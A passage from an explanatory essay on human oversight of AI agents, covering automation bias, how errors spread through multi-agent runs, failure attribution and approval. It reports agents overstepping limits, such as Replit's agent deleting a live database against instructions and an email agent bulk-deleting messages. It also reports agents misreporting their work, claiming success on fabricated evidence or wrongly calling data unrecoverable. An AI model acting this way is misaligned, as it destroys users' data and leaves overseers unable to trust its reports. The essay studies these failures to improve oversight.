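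Some results favour using AI when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay justifying a decision. With ten minutes, people who had a chatbot at the start scored an average of 3.80, compared with 2.75 for those who never had one. With 30 minutes, people who began without it tended to do better. The researchers found no case in their own tests where the chatbot misrepresented the documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch its errors. But with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who worked without it. This suggests another problem for reviewers, since a coordinator who has not read the suppliers' emails has less to compare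 the agent's schedule with.

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the quality of the advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which hurried operators followed a highly reliable aid and matched or beat its performance. Operators with more time tended to ignore its advice and did worse than the aid alone. If the advice is nearly always right, following it raises the average score. But a supervisor's job is to catch the cases where the advice is wrong, and a good average can hide how many of those she misses.

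It also matters whether people make their own assessment before they see the AI's answer. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because they had no time to change their minds. The supervisor of an AI agent normally sees the finished work before making their own assessment, and Swaroop and colleagues found the large rise in over-reliance when people saw the AI's answer first.

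The evidence is mixed on whether people who must answer for a result check it more carefully, whatever the time limit. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but became worse at judging when to rely on it. Paying participants for accuracy worked better in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They followed less bad advice and got more answers right, though they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and found the work harder than before. Accountability can evidently make people put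 in more effort, but they may not direct it where it is needed.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current state of the work. Yet the operator has to take over when the machine fails, which is likely to be when the job is hardest. For example, an operator who has not run a plant by hand for a year may have to do it during an emergency.

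Complacency is a separate problem, in which people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. It can develop quickly, and a visible failure may end it, at least for a while. Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong output, as the coordinator did when she approved the new date, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Loss of skill should develop more slowly than complacency and be harder to reverse. Even when they check, people who have lost the skill may not recognise an error that a complacent expert could still find.

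There is some direct evidence that relying on AI makes people less alert to its errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that simply gave them answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola expects the problem to be worse in workplaces with tight deadlines and productivity targets, where accepting the system's answer is faster than questioning it.

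Bainbridge's argument about skill needs more caution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the evidence came from industry before modern AI and is applied to code review by analogy, which is imperfect. A plant operator may go months without intervening, while someone who supervises coding agents may correct them several times a day and get some practice that way. On the other hand, a plant usually has alarms to alert the operator, and a silent error in an agent's work triggers none.

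### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and extend it, arguing that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight by today's users could be reinforced in later systems, because builders commonly train models on human feedback. Their paper is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Their claim holds only if less skilled people miss more errors and supervising agents makes people less skilled.

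Knowing the programming language probably helps reviewers resolve silent defects, and there is some evidence for this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates mean little.

There is much less evidence for the second. One interviewee in the same study felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. But in the experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at resolving defects than people with less. That comparison relies on participants' self-reports at a single point in time, and skilled programmers may have started using agents earlier, which would hide any decline. The improvement in the second round also shows that people can learn from supervising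 agents if they find out what they missed, but it occurred within a single session, so it can't show the effect of months at work.

Studies of programmers give a mixed picture of whether people stop checking. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% reported reading every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed them spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of the 16 programmers who had let AI write the code then examined it by hand. These people had not given up on oversight, but they were mostly working alongside an AI assistant, so they had followed the work more closely than someone who returns to find it finished.

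Checking may even become more tiring with AI. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload at every level of experience. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the claim, that AI takes over the thinking and people stop doing it. But oversight may decline in another way, with people checking less because it is hard work.

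*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, comes closer to the change Bainbridge described. Participants reported moving from writing code to supervising it, because they wrote less rather than because they reviewed more. If programmers learn to recognise bad code by writing code, the participants were getting less of that practice, with no extra reviewing to make up for it. The study did not test whether they had become worse at finding errors.

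A proper test would compare people who supervise agents with colleagues who still do the work themselves, measuring how many planted errors each group finds at the start and again many months later. It would also need to separate lost skill from inattention, perhaps by telling participants that an error is present and seeing whether they can then find it. None of these studies did this, so the evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim is stronger for attention than for skill.

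Even that test would miss one group they worry about, people who learn a job while AI does most of it and never acquire the skill. Their performance would show no decline because it had never been high. They might not notice the problem either. The less experienced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved fewer of the silent defects, but their confidence was not correspondingly lower.

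## How one wrong assumption spreads through a task

A silent error in finished work often began in the first few steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing project folder. At its second step, it ran a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, writing every page of the site in the wrong place. No error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished pages to the project's version history and got a message that it was not in a project folder.

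The error began when the agent assumed that silence meant success. That assumption stayed in the agent's record of its work, and each later step built on it. When several agents work together, a wrong assumption can also reach the others through messages or shared files, as the wrong date did through the kitchen company's calendar. An agent may eventually act on it in an outside system, for example by cancelling a booking or charging a card. Before that happens, someone can correct the error by discarding the work and starting again. Afterwards, they also have to repair the outside change, if that is still possible.

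### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent has the same probability e of making an error at every step, and each step is independent of the others. The probability of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per step is e, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step task has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 100-step task has a 63% chance. To bring the risk for 100 steps down to 10%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

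The formula shows why long tasks need very reliable steps, but it predicts their actual failure rate poorly because errors in real runs are not independent and agents correct some of them.

One error can make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment by Sinha and others, who inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work and found that its accuracy on later steps fell. It also cites figures for an older coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The coding figures are weaker evidence, because hard tasks cause more failed edits throughout. The drop in accuracy that Sinha and others found may not occur in every current agent, because it did not appear in the models they tested with extended reasoning switched on, as Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) note in *When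 Should a Human Take Back Control?*

Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in records of coding agents and in benchmark runs. In both, they predicted later errors better when they took earlier ones into account. They call the analysis exploratory, and the coding sessions on which they tested their predictions contained only 52 errors.

When errors cluster, they can affect fewer tasks, with more errors in each. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 2% risk of error at each step and the other half carry none. The average risk is 1% per step, but only 43% of 100-step tasks would contain an error, compared with 63% if every task carried that 1% risk.

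The forecast also changes if an agent can correct its errors. Of the 610 successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% had recovered from at least one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the effect with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, an agent with no uncorrected errors has a 3% chance of making one, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never corrects its errors, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%. In both cases, 95% of runs contain an error at some point. The model shows why an agent's ability to notice and correct its mistakes can matter as much as how rarely it makes them.

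### Where errors enter and why they last

The main study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on tasks that required finding information or working out an answer. It identified the earliest fault that led to each failure. 42% of these faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

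The researchers measured timing in 88 of the runs. The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run, also a median.

In 72% of the 95 runs, evidence that contradicted the error had appeared in the trace by the time the run failed, but the agents did nothing about it in 88% of these cases. Most often the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

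An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so it returned in a slightly different form.

A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and annotated each trace. The researchers have not measured how often people would agree with its annotations, but they compared them with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels were made to answer a slightly different question.

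The 67% gap shows how long the errors lasted, but a careful observer might have spotted many of them much sooner. The study dated the symptom to the step where the wrong answer appeared as final, or to the end of the run, so an early error that no agent corrects will have a long gap almost by definition.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring how long errors stay hidden. They studied 1,184 failed coding runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. A language model drafted the annotations, and people checked and finalised every label. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and by about step 12 half had reached a point from which the agent never recovered. The first observable sign of failure came around step 16. These runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may make fewer such errors or catch them sooner.

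The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. One agent tried to create a shared folder using sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message that sudo could not be found. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission to create the folder, and created it somewhere else. The error message contained nothing about permission, and the agent could have tested its assumption with a single command.

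Failed runs alone cannot show whether agents usually ignore contrary evidence, because they leave out the runs in which agents used it and succeeded. Zhao and colleagues examined both successful and failed runs and found signs of error about equally often in each (74% and 72%). When signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came while the run could still be saved. Agents can evidently use such evidence, but in many of the failed runs they did not do so in time.

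A supervisor may not learn of the failure from the agent's report. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. This usually began at or after the point from which the run never recovered.

### Orders that had not arrived

The closest measured parallel to the coordinator's misread date is in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). *Vending-Bench* had AI agents run a simulated vending-machine business and order stock from suppliers by email. Agents tended to assume that goods had arrived as soon as the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation came, although the delivery might not come until later that day. When they tried to restock the machine in the morning, they failed because the goods weren't there.

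Checking the stock again that evening would have solved the problem, but agents often built further mistakes on the first. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting a financial crime. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the delivery, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

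All the models had runs that went off course, and Backlund and Petersson report that these usually began when the model misjudged a delivery. However, each model had only five runs, and all the models are now old.

Newer models can keep such a business going for longer. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models managed competing machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A later version of the single-business test includes late and failed deliveries. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the company that built the test estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, but even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

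*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a harder version of the job. Each agent ran 20 machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days, and its orders took three days to arrive. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program. Among other problems, the agents struggled to manage the stock they had committed to buy.

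All these scores also depend on prices and the choice of products, so an agent could read every date correctly and still lose money. The scores therefore do not measure how often a current model mistakes an expected delivery for a completed one.

### From one agent to the next

When agents divide a task, each works from what the others pass on, and some of the context can get lost. In 10 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the failure began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the user's request, so the team worked on the wrong question. An agent that checked the answer against that version of the request could have approved it without making a mistake of its own.

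One agent can also treat another's guess as fact. The same paper describes how a system called HyperAgent tried to repair a slider in a plotting program. One of its agents wrote a test that opened a window and needed a person to move the slider by hand, which nobody did. The agent still reported to the planning agent that the problem "has been resolved", but ended its report with "The above output is just an example". Despite this warning, the planning agent thanked it for the results, declared that the solution had passed testing, and finished the task.

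In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faulty handoffs by deliberately losing, delaying or altering messages between agents, in experiments covering more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures they could fully classify, 21% gave no immediate warning. When only part of a message's content went missing, the figure was 76%. A missing message may leave the next agent waiting, but an incomplete one can look normal, so the agent accepts it and continues.

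When their messages contained faults, agents in a flat arrangement completed 53% of tasks, while agents working in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the flat arrangement often gave an agent another route to the evidence it needed. The supplier's email could have provided such a route at the kitchen company, but the other agents took their dates only from the calendar.

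In matched comparisons, switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19% and 27%. The gap is plausible because even a very capable model cannot use information that never reaches it. The researchers caused the faults themselves, so their results show what happens after a bad handoff but not how often bad handoffs occur.

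Errors can also arise when agents exchange answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents did this over several rounds. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers. For example, a group might settle on an answer too early or drop a correct one that only a minority supported. Checking each agent's first answer would not have prevented these failures.

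Adding agents does not always make an error worse. Yan and colleagues cite one study in which a single planted error spread through systems built on six frameworks and led the agents to agree on something false. They also cite another in which made-up claims faded as they passed from agent to agent. Accurate information faded too, so agents at the end of the chain had less to check the remaining false claims against.

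### Changes that outlast the agent

Most research on agent failures uses closed test environments. In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent touched a shared or third-party system, so those runs show little about lasting damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a separate run to show how such damage happens. In that run, an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model worked at a simulated software company.

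The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent had logged in to the company's chat system as an administrator. Early in the run, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". After several failed attempts to find the repository by guessing and searching, it sent a message beginning "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

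The agent had evidence of both mistakes. The staff directory listed two people called Alex Turner, and the message window showed that the recipient was Mike Chen. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. Restoring it to an earlier point would have removed its false record of having asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name and Mike Chen would still have had the message.

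*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) divides outside effects into reversible ones, ones that someone can compensate for, and irreversible ones. Changing an account name is reversible because an administrator can change it back. A company can compensate for a second payment by refunding it, although the customer may have been short of money in the meantime. Sending an email is irreversible.

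Restoring an agent can cause new damage. If the restored record ends just before the agent made a payment, the agent may make the payment again. Conventional software can prevent this by giving each request a unique key, so the bank recognises and ignores a repeat. But an agent may write the request slightly differently the second time, so the new key may not match the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research that produced a double payment this way while testing five systems for restoring agents.

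Duplicates can also happen without a restart. Suppose an agent renews a $1,200 subscription. The payment service charges the card, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. In Sah and colleagues' main experiment, which used two small open models, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. On five tasks where the receiving service had no protection against repeats, retrying duplicated the effect every time.

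More capable models avoid many of these duplicates by checking before they retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and other office tasks, and instructed them to perform every action exactly once. The strongest models duplicated the first request in only 0.5% of cases when a check could show whether it had gone through, but in 56% when it was still on its way.

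Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this second problem. An agent that checks and finds no payment cannot tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. If it always resends lost requests, it will also resend some that are about to succeed. It can safely wait only if it knows the longest a request could take, and few services publish that. Asking a person or leaving the payment unresolved would avoid the duplicate, but the work would remain unfinished.

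The agents' final reports were little help, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In some cases the agent had no reason to suspect otherwise, such as when the network delivered a request twice and the agent received an ordinary confirmation. Li introduced all these faults deliberately, so the percentages do not measure how often agents charge people twice in everyday use.

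Agents have also done lasting damage outside the laboratory. Yan and colleagues describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. A user who believed that report might not have tried to recover it.

### Between organisations

All the agents in the kitchen example belonged to one company, which could stop them and correct their records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this singular governance and contrasts it with two other arrangements. In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them all. In both arrangements, failures can arise from interactions that no single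 organisation's controls cover.

Suppose the restaurant had its own agent. It reads the apology for the delayed oven, postpones the reopening, cancels the kitchen staff's shifts and tells a food supplier's agent to hold the first delivery. The kitchen company's trace ends with the email it sent. The restaurant's trace begins with that email, a clear message from a trusted contractor, which the restaurant's agent interpreted correctly. A reviewer at either business could check every step in their own records without seeing how the misread date led to the cancelled shifts.

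Agents can also exchange more messages than people have time to review. Six agents can form 15 pairs, and 12 agents can form 66. Not every pair will communicate, but each pair that does adds another place where an agent can mistake an assumption for a fact. Even in the test of Magentic-One, where all five agents belonged to one system, a single question took 90 messages. When agents belong to different organisations, a supervisor may be unable to see half of the conversation.

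There is much less evidence about these failures than about those inside a single system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers a framework for thinking about them and notes gaps in the research behind it. In the example, the kitchen company could correct its calendar in seconds, but someone would still have to phone the restaurant to find out what its agent had done with the wrong date.

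## Finding where a failure began and who authorised it

The kitchen company can phone the restaurant to learn what damage the wrong date did. To prevent a repeat, it also has to find out where the work went wrong and who, if anyone, agreed to the result. Both may remain unclear even if its logs contain every message and calendar change. Researchers call the search for the mistake "failure attribution". They try to identify, from the trace of a failed run, which agent was responsible and which step caused the task to fail.

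### Origin, decisive step and symptom

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that contained the right information. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the film just below it instead. At step 19, the team reported five shared films, when there were six. That report accurately repeated the count from the faulty comparison, so checking only step 19 would not have shown where the error began.

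Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who assembled a collection of 184 failed runs called Who&When. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that everything before it stays the same and the later steps adjust to the correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the run after someone corrects what agent i did at step t. The error is decisive if:

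Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The corrected run never took place, so the people labelling the data have to imagine how it would have gone.

The decisive step can differ from the origin of the failure, which is the earliest step with an error that led to the final result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared the two in 88 Who&When runs. They were the same step in 40 runs, but in 37 the origin came before the human-labelled decisive step, by a median of three steps. Usually a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. In the other 11 runs the origin came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure. An AI model, Claude, identified the origins, but the researchers checked those 11 cases by hand.

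Who gets the blame can depend on how the start of a failure is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it at the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, the paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places it at the step that introduced the error, provided that no agent later repaired it.

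At the kitchen company, the second rule points to the scheduling agent's reading of "04/03". The first rule could point to the coordinator, since her approval was supposed to be the check. Both rules are meant to help developers find which part of a system to repair. A manager who used the first rule to judge the coordinator would be assuming that she had a real opportunity to catch the error, even though the prompt showed no dates.

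Some failures have no decisive action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined tasks in which agents had to leave a database in the right state. It looked for the earliest change that made that state unreachable, and in most failures there was none. The agent had left something undone, so the paper labelled the point where it gave up.

The fault can also lie outside the agents. Who&When includes 58 runs of a hand-built system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one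 that browsed the web. Some of those agents may have made serious mistakes before the filter ended the work, so some of the labels may be right. But anyone who has to name an agent cannot record that the filter stopped the run.

### How often people and models find the step

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the Who&When runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the sites themselves to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The coordinator's careful review took four minutes, so she would struggle to investigate many failures this way.

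Language models can speed up the search for where a failure began. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues first tested them in 2025, the best methods correctly identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Methods have since improved, but their accuracy varies greatly between tests.

| Test | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
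| Who&When, best result in 2025 | 184, natural errors | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184, natural errors | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 300, planted errors | about 8 in the full collection | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' test | 220, natural errors | not reported | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural errors | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

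The tests differ in their definitions, language models and what they count as a step, so the table cannot show how much accuracy falls with length alone. The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, whose builders planted a single error at a known step in each run, and planted errors may be easier to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step by reading each step of the agent's reasoning separately. In two of the eight systems in Who&When Pro, it succeeded in 95–100% of runs, even though it never compared one step with another and so could not have traced the error through the run.

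In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the labels learned to rely on this pattern. They scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without such training lost at most nine points. Deng and colleagues did not train their method on the labels, so this flaw probably explains little of its 80% result. That result still comes from short runs with planted errors. On a different collection, a similar program that read one turn at a time found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

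LongRCA Bench is closer to a long office task, because its runs continue for a median of 48 steps after the error that caused the failure. The best method names the responsible agent correctly 51.1% of the time, only a modest gain over the 40.3% scored by always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

People also disagree about where these runs went wrong. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in 40%. In 38% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone tested the models. A low score may therefore reflect a difference of opinion about where a failure began, as well as a model's inability to find it.

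People can agree on which step was critical in a failed run. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement on the critical step, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 in coding runs averaging 120.

An answer that is a few steps off may still save time, because a reviewer could start with the nearby steps before reading the whole log. On the hand-built Who&When runs, *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step at most 29% of the time, but came within five steps up to 53% of the time. On LongRCA Bench, however, the best method came within five steps in only 37% of runs.

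Failures are also harder to trace when the log is incomplete. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause because the logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. On their own test, one method found the right step in 30% of runs when it had full records, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup. Similarly, the kitchen company's log records that the coordinator approved the update, but an investigator would also need to know what the prompt showed her.

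### Rerunning the work

Diagnosing a failure from a finished trace involves guessing what would have happened otherwise. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading alone cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run. For example, an agent might make an arithmetic slip early on and misread a policy later. The trace would show both mistakes, but may not show which one spoiled the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the system to the point where the suspected cause occurred, change only that, and let the agent continue.

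Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test on this principle. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Some of the tasks invite the scheduling agent's mistake, since they include delivery dates handwritten with the day before the month. After a failure, a second model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the office to its state just before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It does the same with the agent's original action, in case the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The score is:

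causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If four of five attempts succeed with the replacement and one of five without it, the score is 60 percentage points. The best of 13 recent models averaged 51 points over 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures. A supervising model watched 87 runs, saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. It did not know which runs would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five models tested as a live supervisor. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight.

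Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit when they had a model monitor unfinished coding runs. Its warnings that a run had passed the point of recovery were right 82% of the time, but it missed at least 71% of the runs that had done so, and its warnings typically gave no advance notice. The monitor did better when it was given the task's requirements as well as its name. A supervisor who understands what the work is meant to achieve may have the same advantage.

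A successful rerun does not prove that the failure began at the repaired step, because a good action late in a run can make up for an earlier mistake. The rerun also has to start from a faithful copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated system at 24 points and restored several copies of each. The copies always behaved like one another, but they departed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the system's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The final result was the same throughout, so the flaw would have misled only someone studying the individual steps.

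Outside a simulation, a company can rerun its scheduling agent on the supplier's email to see whether it misreads the date again. But the company cannot take back the apology to the customer, restore another firm's agent to its earlier state, or have the coordinator decide again without knowing how the first decision turned out.

### What an approval authorises

Even a complete account of what caused a failure would not show who agreed to the result. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay published by Tech Policy Press, Huang (2026) separates three levels of authorisation. At the task level, a user tells the agent what they want. At the operation level, permissions and prompts determine which individual actions it may take. At the outcome level, the consequences appear. Huang argues that no major governance framework connects the outcome level to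 the other two.

The kitchen company authorised a task when it asked its scheduling agent to keep installations in line with deliveries. The coordinator authorised an operation when she approved the calendar update. An oven then arrived at a restaurant with no one there to install it, an outcome nobody had authorised.

Huang observes that a log might record 47 approvals but not what they led to. Suppose the coordinator had also received prompts to cancel the van, release the technician and send the customer a new date. Each action would have been sensible if the oven was coming in April. She could have approved all of them without getting a chance to consider whether it was, because every prompt would have been based on the April date. A longer list of approvals would make her look more involved without showing that she had agreed to the result.

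Approvals are still evidence that a person had a formal chance to refuse, and sometimes that person should have seen where the actions were leading. An accountant who approves 47 payments to an unknown supplier cannot easily claim to have considered only one payment at a time. Whether a series of approvals amounts to consent therefore depends on what the approver could see and reasonably predict.

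Huang cites estimates that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible, and that only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

Huang uses the three levels to explain several real incidents. The levels fit best where nobody had considered the harmful action in advance. In other cases the user had expressly forbidden the action, but nothing enforced the instruction.

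### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur and investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build a software prototype on top of his database of business contacts. He had delegated the programming to the agent but set limits, some of them in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 records of people who did not exist. Huang, drawing on Fortune's reporting, describes the fake records as an attempt to cover the damage, but the records alone cannot establish that motive.

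Lemkin could have stopped the deletion only by watching for that command or removing the agent's access to the database. Replit could have prevented such deletions for every user by keeping live data out of the agent's reach during development. Lemkin discovered the loss while still using the agent, and then received a false report that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit then announced that it would separate development databases from live ones.

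Under the rule Zhang, Yin and colleagues use, the agent's deletion was a decisive error because a different command would have saved the records. A permission setting that blocked the command would also have saved them. A trace of the agent's steps shows the command but may not show anyone choosing the permissions, because Replit had designed them long before the run began.

### The AWS outage

Amazon's engineers had authorised an AI coding tool to help with their work. In December 2025, according to Huang, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment to fix a problem, causing a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Huang argues that nobody had authorised the tool to judge that this was the right repair. Huang also notes that Amazon had set a target for engineers' use of the tool weeks before the outage, but the timing does not show that the target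 contributed to it.

The interruption was visible at the time, but the tool's role became widely known only when the Financial Times reported it in February 2026. Amazon rejected the newspaper's interpretation and attributed the incident to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the incident had affected a single service, used for tracking cloud costs, in one region. It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

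Both accounts can be true. The outage would not have happened if the tool had chosen a different repair, or if the engineer's permissions had been narrower. By calling it "user error", Amazon attributed the outage to the second cause and placed the fault with the user, although whoever designed the access controls, or allowed changes without a second reviewer, could also have stopped the deletion.

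### A researcher's inbox

Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't take action until I tell you to". Huang reports that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent then began deleting messages in bulk.

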